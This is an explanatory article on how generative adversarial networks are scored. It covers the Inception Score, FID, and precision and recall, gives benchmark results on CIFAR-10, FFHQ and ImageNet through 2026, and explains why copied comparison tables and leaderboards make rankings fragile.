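# Comparing GANs by benchmark scores: the record since 2014 and why rankings are fragile

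## What is a GAN, and how is it given a score?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to generate images by training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training photographs rather than from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve until the forgeries pass for the real thing. Researchers went on to develop many variants, and they came to rely on two automatic scores to show that new ones made better images than old ones: the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Later they also used a pair of measures called precision and recall. Older kinds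 of generative model didn't need these scores, but GANs did because of how they learn.

### Two networks, one objective

The whole game fits in one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the image that the generator makes from them, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. E stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

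For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated images. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this into the formula for V and found that V becomes −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. The game therefore has exactly one solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator, unable to tell real images from generated ones, outputs ½ for every image.

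That result assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, training alternates small steps for the two networks, and the 2014 experiments used one discriminator step for each generator step. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude images with near certainty, so the term log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and gives the generator little signal about how to improve. Practitioners therefore usually train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same solution and gives a much stronger signal at the start.

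V cannot serve as a score because it measures a generator only against its current discriminator. A value near −log 4 could mean a perfect generator or a weak discriminator. V also doesn't reliably settle during training. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a toy example in which one player changes x to minimize xy, the other changes y to minimize −xy, and gradient descent circles the solution at (0, 0) without ever reaching it.

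The best-known training failure is mode dropping. A mode is a cluster of similar images in the data, such as the sevens in a collection of handwritten digits, and a generator drops a mode when it stops producing that kind of image. In the extreme case, mode collapse, it produces the same image whatever random numbers go in. Salimans and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator processing each image separately. Its output doesn't reflect how similar the generator's images are to one another, so they all drift towards whichever point the discriminator currently rates most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the images move together to another one without ever spreading out. Salimans and colleagues partly fixed the problem by letting the discriminator compare the images within a batch. Mode dropping makes GANs harder to rank because each image from a generator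 with this fault may look flawless.

### Why likelihood and the human eye both failed

Researchers have a standard test for many other generative models. They hold back some real images during training, then compute how probable the model makes them. A better model gives these unseen images a higher probability. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) calls models that allow this test explicit and GANs implicit. A GAN generates images but contains no expression for p_g(x), the probability of an image x under the model, so researchers can't read off the probability of a held-out image.

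The 2014 paper used a workaround, the Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on each generated image and treats the sum of the bumps as the generator's density. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the GAN reached a log-likelihood of 225 by this method, against 214 for the best of three older models. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves warned that the estimate has high variance and works badly for data with many dimensions. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) later reported that samples from the true distribution of MNIST digits scored 243, while a simple model built with k-means clustering scored 313, so a higher score does not reliably indicate a better model.

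An exact likelihood would have helped only partly. If a good model is replaced with a mixture that uses it 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%, nearly every image is noise, yet the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, about 4.61. That drop is small, since the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands even for colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces perfect pictures but has a terrible likelihood on new ones. Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent when the data has many dimensions, so image quality has to be measured on the images themselves.

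Judging a GAN by looking at its images is also unreliable, because the lookup table would pass any visual inspection although it has learned nothing. Researchers often tried to rule out copying by showing each generated image beside its nearest neighbour in the training set, measured pixel by pixel. Theis and colleagues shifted crops of training images and gave an example in which a barely visible shift of two pixels changed the nearest neighbour. A model that stored slightly shifted copies would therefore appear to produce original images. Missing variety is even harder to see, because a person can look at only a few hundred samples, which is too few to reveal that a generator makes only a small fraction of all plausible images.

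Paid annotators did not solve the problem either. Salimans and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, equal numbers of real and generated images. The workers sorted 78.7% of them correctly, while the researchers themselves got more than 95% right. Results also changed drastically when workers received feedback on their mistakes, because they learned what to look for. The same generator could look good or bad depending on who judged it and how much they cared. Borji points out that even a perfectly run test of this kind may favour a model that memorises its data or covers only part of it.

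### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed to replace the annotators with a classifier. They took the Inception network, which had learned to sort photographs into the categories of a large labelled collection called ImageNet, and ran it on every generated image. For an image x the network outputs p(y|x), a probability for each label y. The average of these outputs over all the generated images is p(y). The Inception Score (IS) is

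$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over labels of p(y|x) · log(p(y|x) / p(y)). It measures how far the labels for one image depart from the average. The score is high when the network classifies each image confidently and when the labels differ from image to image. The exponential only makes the numbers easier to compare. Because part of the score concerns variety, its inventors advised computing it on a large sample, such as 50,000 images.

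For example, suppose the labels are "cat" and "dog", and the generator produces unmistakable cats half the time and unmistakable dogs the other half. Each image gets probabilities (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the average is (½, ½). For every image the divergence is 1 · log(1 / ½) = log 2, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2. If the generator produces only cats, every image gets (1, 0), the average is also (1, 0), the divergence is log 1 = 0, and the score is exp(0) = 1. A generator that produces only unrecognisable blurs, each with probabilities (½, ½), also scores 1. The score is therefore roughly the number of classes the generator produces recognisably. It ranges from 1 to the number of labels, which is 1,000 for a classifier trained on the usual ImageNet categories.

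Some evidence suggested that the Inception Score tracked human opinion. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score, the workers' accuracy at telling generated images from photographs dropped from 78.7% to 71.4%. Real images got the highest score, and models that had even partially collapsed scored low.

However, the formula uses no real images, so a generator that has learned one good picture per class and repeats it endlessly gets a perfect score. The score's inventors also cautioned that optimising it directly would produce images that fool the classifier but don't look like anything. *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) cites an experiment that did this. The generator in that experiment scored 900.15, while real images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, score around 10.

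### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which largely replaced the Inception Score, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017). The paper is mainly about giving the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates, and Heusel and colleagues needed a measure to show that this helped. They objected that the Inception Score never compares generated images with real ones. FID makes that comparison in four steps.

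1. Collect two sets of images. One is the reference set of real images, for which they used the whole training set. The other consists of 50,000 images from the generator.
2. Run every image through the Inception network, but ignore the labels. Record the activations of the last pooling layer instead: 2,048 numbers, or features, that describe the content of the image.
3. For each of the two sets, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
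4. Treat each set as a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, and compute the distance between the two.

With m and C for the mean and covariance of the generated set, and m_w and C_w for those of the real one, the last step is

$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term compares spread and correlation, and Tr in it is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and FID is zero if the means and covariances match exactly. Although the D stands for "distance", the number that papers report is a squared distance.

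With a single feature the matrices shrink to ordinary variances, and the trace becomes σ1² + σ2² − 2σ1σ2. The formula then takes the simple form that Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet's work of 1957:

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

For means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, this gives (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2.

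The one-dimensional form also shows that FID can detect mode dropping but can't distinguish between distributions with the same mean and covariance. Suppose half the real images have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A generator that drops the first mode and produces only images with a value of +1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so its FID is 1 + 1 = 2. But a generator whose feature values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets an FID of exactly 0, even though nearly all its images have feature values that no real image has.

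Heusel and colleagues used only means and covariances for practical reasons, and chose the Gaussian because it assumes the least beyond those two quantities. Wu explains that the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on the true squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two feature distributions. So if the means and covariances are exact, any error from the approximation understates the difference between real and generated features.

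To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in six ways: random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white specks, and replacement of some faces with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, improved as the damage increased. This is good evidence that FID detects gross faults better than the Inception Score does. It is much weaker evidence that FID can rank two good generators whose scores differ by a point or two, because their faults are unlike the damage in this test. Later work found cases where FID disagrees with human judgment, and also found that it depends on the number of images and on how the code resizes them.

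FID fixed a flaw in the Inception Score. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that a generator making only one picture per class gets a poor FID, because its images don't vary within each class. They also note that a "memory GAN" that stored the training images and reproduced them would do extremely well on both scores, so neither score distinguishes a generator that has learned from one that has copied.

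### Precision and recall: what FID merges

A generator can fail by making bad images or by leaving good ones out. FID rises in both cases, so the score alone doesn't show which failure occurred. In the two-kinds example, where the real images have features −1 and +1 and the generator makes only +1, FID is 2. If the roles are swapped, so that all real images are at +1 and half the generator's images are bad ones at −1, FID is still 2 because the formula is symmetric.

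Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, used two terms from classification to separate these failures. Precision is the share of generated images that are realistic, and recall is the share of the variety in real images that the generator covers. In the first case above, precision is 1 and recall is ½, and in the second these values are swapped.

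They then showed the same thing with real pictures. They fixed a reference set with five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared it with sets that contained between one and ten classes. The sets with one class too few and one class too many had similar FIDs but very different precision and recall. Trained models could also have nearly the same FID and different flaws. Two GANs trained on MNIST had FIDs of 32 and 29, but one produced realistic images of only some of the ten digits, while the other seemed to cover all ten but produced poor images. Two GANs trained on CelebA, with FIDs of 65 and 62, differed in a similar way.

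Their method returned a whole curve of precision and recall values for each model, and it relied on sorting features into clusters, a step whose outcome varies from run to run. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, replaced it with a definition that gives just two numbers. It starts from the features of 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, taken from another image classifier, VGG-16. Around each real image it draws a sphere just large enough to reach that image's third-nearest real neighbour. Together the spheres approximate the region where real images lie. A second set of spheres, drawn in the same way around the generated images, marks out what the generator can make. Write Φ_r and Φ_g for the two sets of features, and let f(φ, Φ) be 1 if the point φ lies inside at least one sphere of the set Φ, and 0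 otherwise. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi_g} f(\phi, \Phi_r) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi_r} f(\phi, \Phi_g)$$

Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the real region, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the generated region. Extending each sphere to a more distant neighbour raises both numbers, so scores computed with different settings are not comparable.

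Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried their measure on four versions of StyleGAN, a generator of high-resolution faces. The versions differed in training time and in truncation, which draws the random inputs from a narrower range to produce cleaner but more uniform pictures. Two of the four had nearly the same FID, although one made high-quality faces with somewhat reduced variety and the other kept the variety but made almost all of its faces visibly broken. The two differed clearly in precision. The version with the best FID of the four had obvious distortions in some faces, and a heavily truncated version with excellent but similar-looking faces had a poor FID. In these cases, FID put far more weight on variety than on the quality of each picture. Whether that is a fault depends on what the generator is for, but the broken faces probably have little use.

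### The benchmark datasets

Most published scores refer to one of five collections of images.

| Dataset | Content | Number of images | Usual width in pixels | Does the generator receive a class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles | 60,000, of which 50,000 for training | 32 | Sometimes |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | About 200,000 | 64 to 256 | Rarely |
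| LSUN | Scenes and objects, one category at a time, most often bedrooms | About 3 million bedrooms | 64 to 256 | No |
| FFHQ | Portraits from the photo site Flickr | 70,000 | 256 to 1,024 | No |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | About 1.3 million | 32 to 256, sometimes more | Usually |

The last column matters because labels affect sample quality. A class-conditional generator receives a label along with its random numbers, so a user can choose to generate a goldfish or a lemon. An unconditional generator must learn without labels what kinds of image exist and in what proportions. Labels help even when they are used only during training. Salimans and colleagues found that sample quality dropped considerably when they removed the labels. Conditional and unconditional results on CIFAR-10 therefore belong in separate tables.

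ImageNet is the hardest of the five because of its variety. In 2016, at 128 pixels, the same group generated animals with recognisable fur, eyes and noses but impossible bodies. Almost a hundred of ImageNet's thousand classes are dog breeds and about ten are cats, so a generator trains on far more images of dogs than of anything else.

### Why FIDs from different datasets do not compare

FID scores from different datasets are not on the same scale. A GAN with an FID of 10 on faces is therefore not necessarily better than one with an FID of 20 on CIFAR-10.

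The best FID a generator can realistically reach differs between datasets. Lucic and colleagues computed FID between two sets of real images from the same dataset, with samples of up to 10,000 images. Even a perfect generator could hardly beat the resulting scores, which were 1.25 for MNIST, 2.27 for CelebA, 2.60 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 5.19 for CIFAR-10. An FID of 5 would be about as good as real data on CIFAR-10 but clearly worse than real data on CelebA.

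Subtracting these floors would not make scores comparable across datasets. Heusel and colleagues trained two well-known designs, DCGAN and WGAN-GP, on both CIFAR-10 and LSUN bedrooms. With their training rule, DCGAN scored 36.9 on CIFAR-10 and 57.5 on bedrooms, while WGAN-GP scored 24.8 and 9.5. By these scores, bedrooms are harder than CIFAR-10 for DCGAN but much easier for WGAN-GP, so no fixed conversion between the datasets could fit both results.

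FID also depends on how varied the data is. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored BigGAN, a large class-conditional generator, separately on individual ImageNet classes. For lemons and broccoli its recall was very low, meaning it missed much of the variation among the real photographs, yet its FID was quite good. Lemons look much alike, so their features have little spread, and a generator that misses most of that spread can still be close to the real data in FID. For the same reason, a good FID is easier to get on a dataset of aligned faces than on one with a thousand kinds of object.

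Resolution changes the generator's task, even when the photographs are the same. The Inception network takes input of one fixed size, so the scoring code enlarges a 32-pixel image and shrinks a 1,024-pixel one before computing any features. At 32 pixels, the real ImageNet photographs are blurred when they reach the network, so a generator only has to match that blur. At 256 pixels, it must also reproduce details such as fur and eyes to score well.

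## How have the reported scores changed since 2014?

The scores in GAN papers have improved greatly since 2014, but researchers have also changed the metric twice, from likelihood estimates to the Inception Score in 2016 and then to FID after 2017. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, the best FID reported for a GAN fell from 6.95 in 2018 to 1.56 in May 2026. Other kinds of generator have reached lower FIDs, and one that, like a GAN, makes an image in a single step reached 1.05 in October 2026.

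### From Parzen windows to FID

The Parzen window estimate, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014, starts with N images x₁, …, x_N from the generator. For a test image x with D pixels, it computes

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{D/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the reported score is the average of log p̂(x) over the test images. The evaluator chooses σ, the width of the bumps, on a separate set of images. The exponential falls off so quickly that only the few generated images nearest to x contribute much to the sum, and "nearest" here means nearest pixel by pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even a very large sample rarely contains a close match for a given test digit.

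This measure favours blurry images. Suppose the sevens in a dataset vary around their average image with a total variance of V across all pixels. The squared distance between two random sevens is then 2V on average, but between a random seven and the average image it is only V. If a generator outputs only that blurred average, its output is typically closer to a new seven than another real seven is. That is probably why the k-means model of Theis and colleagues, which outputs such averages, outscored real digits. The first GAN's narrow lead on this measure is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its digits, and none of the later comparisons below uses the measure.

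The Inception Score lasted longer. It still appears beside FID in many ImageNet tables, including the October 2026 table in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026). In that table, VAR-d30, a model that builds up an image from coarse to fine, has the highest Inception Score, 323.1, but its FID of 1.92 is far behind the best, 1.05.

Papers now lead with FID, which *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) calls the dominant metric for image generation. The usual version, FID-50K, compares 50,000 generated images with a reference set, which on ImageNet is normally the whole training set. Groups still differ on some details, such as whether they give the generator equal numbers of each class label or draw the labels at random.

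### CIFAR-10 and FFHQ

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simplified GAN called R3GAN and compared its scores with those of older models. All the CIFAR-10 scores below come from that comparison except the one for WGAN-GP, which Heusel and colleagues measured. "Unreported" means that the detail is missing from the comparison, although the model's own paper may include it.

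| Year | Model | FID on CIFAR-10 | Generated samples | Reference set | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WGAN-GP | 24.8 | 50,000 | Training set | Unreported |
| 2018 | BigGAN | 14.73 | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| 2020 | StyleGAN2 with ADA | 2.42 | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| 2021 | TransGAN | 9.26 | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| 2021 | ViTGAN | 6.66 | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
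| 2021 | StyleGAN3-R with ADA | 10.83 | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| 2022 | StyleGAN-XL* | 1.85 | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| 2025 | R3GAN | 1.96 | 50,000 | Unreported | Until convergence |

The asterisk marks a GAN whose discriminator contains a network pretrained on ImageNet, which can lower FID without making the images look better. ADA is a training technique that alters the images shown to the discriminator so that it cannot memorise a small dataset.

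Nearly all of the improvement came before 2021. FID fell by more than 22 points between WGAN-GP and StyleGAN2 with ADA, and by less than one point in the next five years. Newer models were not always better. TransGAN and ViTGAN introduced transformer networks to GANs but scored worse than a StyleGAN2 model from the year before.

Several of these scores are below 5.19, the floor that Lucic and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. They computed that floor from smaller samples, which raise FID, so the lower scores don't mean that the generated images are better than real ones.

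Huang and colleagues trained R3GAN with class labels on CIFAR-10, but their comparison table doesn't show which of the older models also had that help.

For FFHQ, the collection of portraits, the comparison gives neither sample sizes nor reference sets. The most important differences between rows are resolution and training length. These scores come from Huang and colleagues, except the one at 1,024 pixels, which appears in *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field.

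| Year | Model | Width in pixels | Training length | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | StyleGAN2 | 1,024 | Unreported | 2.70 |
| 2020 | StyleGAN2 | 256 | Unreported | 3.78 |
| 2020 | StyleGAN2, short run | 256 | 5 million real images | 7.52 |
| 2020 | StyleGAN2 | 64 | Unreported | 3.32 |
| 2021 | StyleGAN3-T | 256 | Unreported | 4.81 |
| 2021 | StyleGAN3-R | 256 | Unreported | 3.92 |
| 2022 | StyleGAN-XL* | 256 | Unreported | 2.19 |
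| 2025 | R3GAN, short run | 256 | 5 million real images | 7.05 |
| 2025 | R3GAN | 256 | Until convergence | 2.75 |
| 2025 | R3GAN | 64 | Unreported | 1.95 |

StyleGAN2 has four FID scores on FFHQ here, ranging from 2.70 to 7.52. A new model with an FID of 3.5 could be reported as better or worse than StyleGAN2, depending on which score its paper cites. Training length matters even more than resolution in these rows. In the short runs, which stopped after the discriminator had processed five million real images, R3GAN led StyleGAN2 by about half a point. Full training, with settings tuned for it, lowered R3GAN's FID from 7.05 to 2.75, an improvement about nine times as large as that lead.

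### ImageNet at 256 pixels

The table for class-conditional ImageNet starts with BigGAN. Earlier GANs such as SNGAN and SAGAN don't appear in the recent comparisons at this resolution. The scores for the three older models come from *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026), which lists them beside its own. Recent papers label all the scores FID-50K. An epoch is one pass through the roughly 1.3 million training photographs.

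| Year | Model | Parameters in generator | Reference set | Epochs | FID on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BigGAN | 112 million | Unreported | Unreported | 6.95 |
| 2022 | StyleGAN-XL* | 166 million | Unreported | Unreported | 2.30 |
| 2023 | GigaGAN | 569 million | Unreported | 480 | 3.45 |
| 2026 | Adversarial flow, XL/2 | 673 million | Full training set | 125 | 2.38 |
| 2026 | GAT-XL/2 | 602 million | Unreported | 60 | 2.18 |
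| 2026 | CAT-M/2 | 261 million | Full training set | 40 | 1.93 |
| 2026 | CAT-H/2 | 960 million | Full training set | 60 | 1.56 |

The 2026 models all use a shortcut from diffusion models. A ready-made autoencoder compresses each photograph from 196,608 numbers to a grid of 4,096. The GAN learns to produce such grids, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into pictures.

GAT comes from Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*. They wanted to know whether GANs improve steadily with size, as other generators do. At first larger versions failed to train, because the same learning rate changes the output of a wide network more than that of a narrow one. They therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to the width of the network. They also gave the early layers of the generator outputs of their own for the discriminator to judge, because those layers had contributed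 almost nothing. With these changes, FID fell predictably as the training compute C grew, approximately as

$$\text{FID}(C) \approx 3.52 \times 10^5 \cdot C^{-0.456}$$

with C in billions of arithmetic operations. Doubling the compute multiplies FID by 2^(−0.456), or about 0.73. The largest version reached 2.18 in a quarter of the 240 epochs that its main one-step rival, MeanFlow, had needed for 3.43.

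*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the ordinary GAN objective doesn't determine which random input should become which image. The objective requires only that the generated images as a whole resemble the data, so the generator can keep drifting between equally good arrangements. Lin and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between each input and its output, and gradually reduced the penalty during training. In tests with a small model, FID after 20 epochs was above 170 without the penalty and about 54 with the best setting. Their XL model reached an FID of 2.38.

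They then ran the generator's 28 layers two or four times within a single pass, making the network 56 or 112 layers deep without adding parameters. These versions scored 2.08 and 1.94. Both count as one-step generators, but the 112-layer version does about as much computation per image as a 28-layer model that takes four steps. The number of steps is a poor measure of computation in other cases too. StyleGAN-XL needs 1,574 billion operations per image and GAT-XL/2 needs 119 billion, counting the generator alone, but the steps column lists 1 for both.

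CAT, from the same group as GAT, holds the best GAN score in these comparisons. Hyun and colleagues examined GANs that produce an image in stages, with the discriminator judging each stage at its own resolution. They found that the stages often produced different pictures, and the distance between an intermediate output and the final one frequently exceeded 80% of the final image's magnitude. Adding a penalty that pulls the early outputs towards the final one corrected this. CAT-M/2 beat GAT-XL/2 with fewer than half the parameters, and CAT-H/2 reached a score of 1.56.

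### The rivals of GANs

The main rivals to GANs have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, running a large network at each one. Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, reports an FID of 4.59 at 256 pixels for their model with guidance, ADM-G, against 6.95 for BigGAN. Guidance strengthens the influence of the class label while the model generates an image. Its most common form runs the network twice per step, which is why tables show entries such as "250 × 2".

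The victory depended on guidance, without which the same family of models scored 10.94, well behind BigGAN. By FID alone, the lead lasted only a year, until StyleGAN-XL reached 2.30, although it did so with the pretrained network in its discriminator. Diffusion models and the closely related flow models then beat that score too. Lin and colleagues say GANs fell out of favour because they were unstable and hard to scale.

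The score without guidance below comes from Lin and colleagues and the rest from Liang and colleagues.

| Year | Model | Runs of the network per image | FID on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ADM, no guidance | 250 | 10.94 |
| 2021 | ADM-G | 250 × 2 | 4.59 |
| 2023 | DiT-XL/2 | 250 × 2 | 2.27 |
| 2024 | SiT-XL/2 | 250 × 2 | 2.06 |
| 2025 | SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 250 × 2 | 1.42 |
| 2025 | MeanFlow-XL/2 | 1 | 3.43 |
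| 2026 | Drifting, L/2 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 2026 | W-Flow, XL/2 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 2026 | TDAC, XL/2 | 1 | 1.05 |

The methods in the last three rows are the most serious challenge to GANs because they remove their old speed advantage. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, trained W-Flow without a discriminator. At each training step, the generator makes a batch of images, and an algorithm calculates how to move them so that the batch as a whole comes closer to a batch of real images. One part of the calculation pulls the generated images towards the real ones, and another keeps them from bunching together. The generator then learns to produce the moved versions directly. W-Flow's FID of 1.29 was better than that of many diffusion models, and Han and colleagues report that it samples about 100 times as fast as multi-step models with similar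 scores. TDAC, by Liang and colleagues, builds on this idea. Among the moves that should make enough progress, it favours those the network can learn with the least change to its parameters.

GANs still appear to train in fewer epochs. CAT-H/2 reached a score of 1.56 in 60 epochs, while W-Flow's L/2 version was at 1.55 after 384 and needed 1,280 to reach its final 1.35. But CAT-H/2 is about twice as large, and the compute per epoch varies by method. Lin and colleagues trained their XL model for 125 epochs, about half as many as the rival AlphaFlow, yet used 1.88 times as much compute, mostly because of the discriminator. It is therefore still unclear whether GANs need less compute to train.

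Multi-step models have also kept improving. In August 2026, *GenFirst* presented a diffusion model with an FID of 0.988 and described it as the first diffusion model to get below 1.0 without training on the Fréchet distance itself. That qualification is now needed because researchers have begun using the metric as a training objective. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* presents a way to fine-tune existing generators directly on Fréchet distances.

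Adversarial training is also used as a final training step for other kinds of models. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) describes a model called FiST that first learns to imitate a slower teacher in a few steps and then trains against a discriminator. The teacher, SiT-XL/2 with REPA, is listed in the comparisons with an FID of 1.42, so the student scores better than the model it imitates. FiST is not a GAN in the original sense, and its 1.11 doesn't belong in the GAN table, but it shows that the distinction between GANs and other models has become less clear.

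### How comparison tables come about

Research groups usually copy competing models' scores from earlier papers rather than retrain the models. This saves work and avoids accusations that they trained a competitor badly, but one table can then combine results from many different procedures. Liang and colleagues state that their baseline results follow the cited sources and that settings vary between methods. For one comparison, they read W-Flow's results off a graph in the W-Flow paper.

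Copied scores can go out of date. When Lin and colleagues compared their adversarial flow model with GAT, they listed GAT's FID as 2.96, its score after 40 epochs. The final GAT paper reports 2.18 after 60 epochs. Both papers appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The adversarial flow model's 2.38 is clearly better than 2.96 but worse than 2.18. The phrase "new best FID" omits a limit in Lin and colleagues' main claim, which covers only models with the same compressed image format and network design and so excludes both GAT and StyleGAN-XL.

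Papers can also repeat a score without its source. Tables regularly give 34.24 as the one-step score of iCT-XL/2, an early one-step method. Lin and colleagues note that this number comes from a later paper on a competing method, iMM, rather than the paper that introduced iCT. Tables by Hyun and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues give the same score without that note.

Some entries contradict each other. The GAT paper lists ADM at 10.94 with "250 × 2" runs of the network, the notation for guidance, but 10.94 is ADM's score without guidance. With guidance, it scores 4.59. Two tables give RAE+DiT, a strong diffusion model, an FID of 1.13, but one lists 500 runs per image and the other 100. Such errors rarely change which model ranks first, but they suggest that nobody checks most of these rows against the original source.

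The choice of which models to include in a table has a larger effect. In the CAT paper, Hyun and colleagues call 1.56 the new state of the art among one-step models trained from scratch, but their table omits Drifting, which scored 1.54. Liang and colleagues end their GAN section with StyleGAN-XL and omit two GANs, GAT and CAT, so a reader relying on it in October 2026 would put the best GAN score at 2.30 instead of 1.56.

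Even a correctly copied score is usually the best of many. Lin and colleagues report the epoch with the lowest FID, and the FiST paper reports the checkpoint with the lowest FID. Because each measurement contains chance variation, the lowest score in a series tends to be lower than the score the same model would get if measured again. Lin and colleagues also tried twelve guidance settings, which gave FIDs from 2.36 to 2.52. That range is twice as wide as the gap between their 2.38 and StyleGAN-XL's 2.30, so the order of those two scores is weak evidence of which model is better.

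Guidance can change a comparison far more than that. The adversarial flow XL model scores 3.98 without guidance or augmentation of the discriminator's images, which is better than SiT-XL/2's 8.30 without guidance. But SiT-XL/2 leads when both models use guidance.

### Public leaderboards

For several years, many researchers looked up the best score on a website called Papers with Code instead of compiling it themselves. The site linked papers to their software and ranked results in leaderboards, each defined by a task, a dataset and a metric. It had 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the leaderboards are gone and the address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Codesota has a stake in this account because it offers itself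 as a successor, but Coursera gives the same shutdown date and adds that the underlying data remains public.

Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was reviving the site with AI agents that read papers and build the leaderboards automatically, while he checks the results himself. This could remove some copying errors, but a label made of task, dataset and metric would still have no place for the number of samples, the reference set, guidance or training length. For example, the label "Image generation, FFHQ, FID" would cover all ten rows of the FFHQ table above.

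### The same name for different tasks

FID scores can also come from different tasks. *ROAD* (2026) describes a way to turn SDXL, a model that generates images from text, into a one-step generator using only a GAN objective. Its FID of 11.03 is better than that of every competing method in its comparison. This score isn't comparable to CAT's 1.56, because the two models do different tasks and are measured against different reference images.

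That case is easy to spot because the paper is about text, but *IGAN* (Hashim, Al-Shuwaili and colleagues, 2026) is harder to spot. It reports an FID of 15.08 "on ImageNet" and an improvement of 28–33% over state-of-the-art GANs on its two datasets. Its table puts IGAN ahead of BigGAN at 22.77, SNGAN at 26.79 and SAGAN at 34.73.

In the results section, "ImageNet" means 20 of the 1,000 classes (10,336 images), and IGAN produces pictures 64 pixels wide. Hashim and colleagues took the scores for the other three models from other papers and didn't train those models on the same 20 classes, so the table compares different tasks. Twenty classes contain far less variety than a thousand, which makes a low FID easier to get. The BigGAN score also differs from the 6.95 in other tables, which is for all of ImageNet at 256 pixels.

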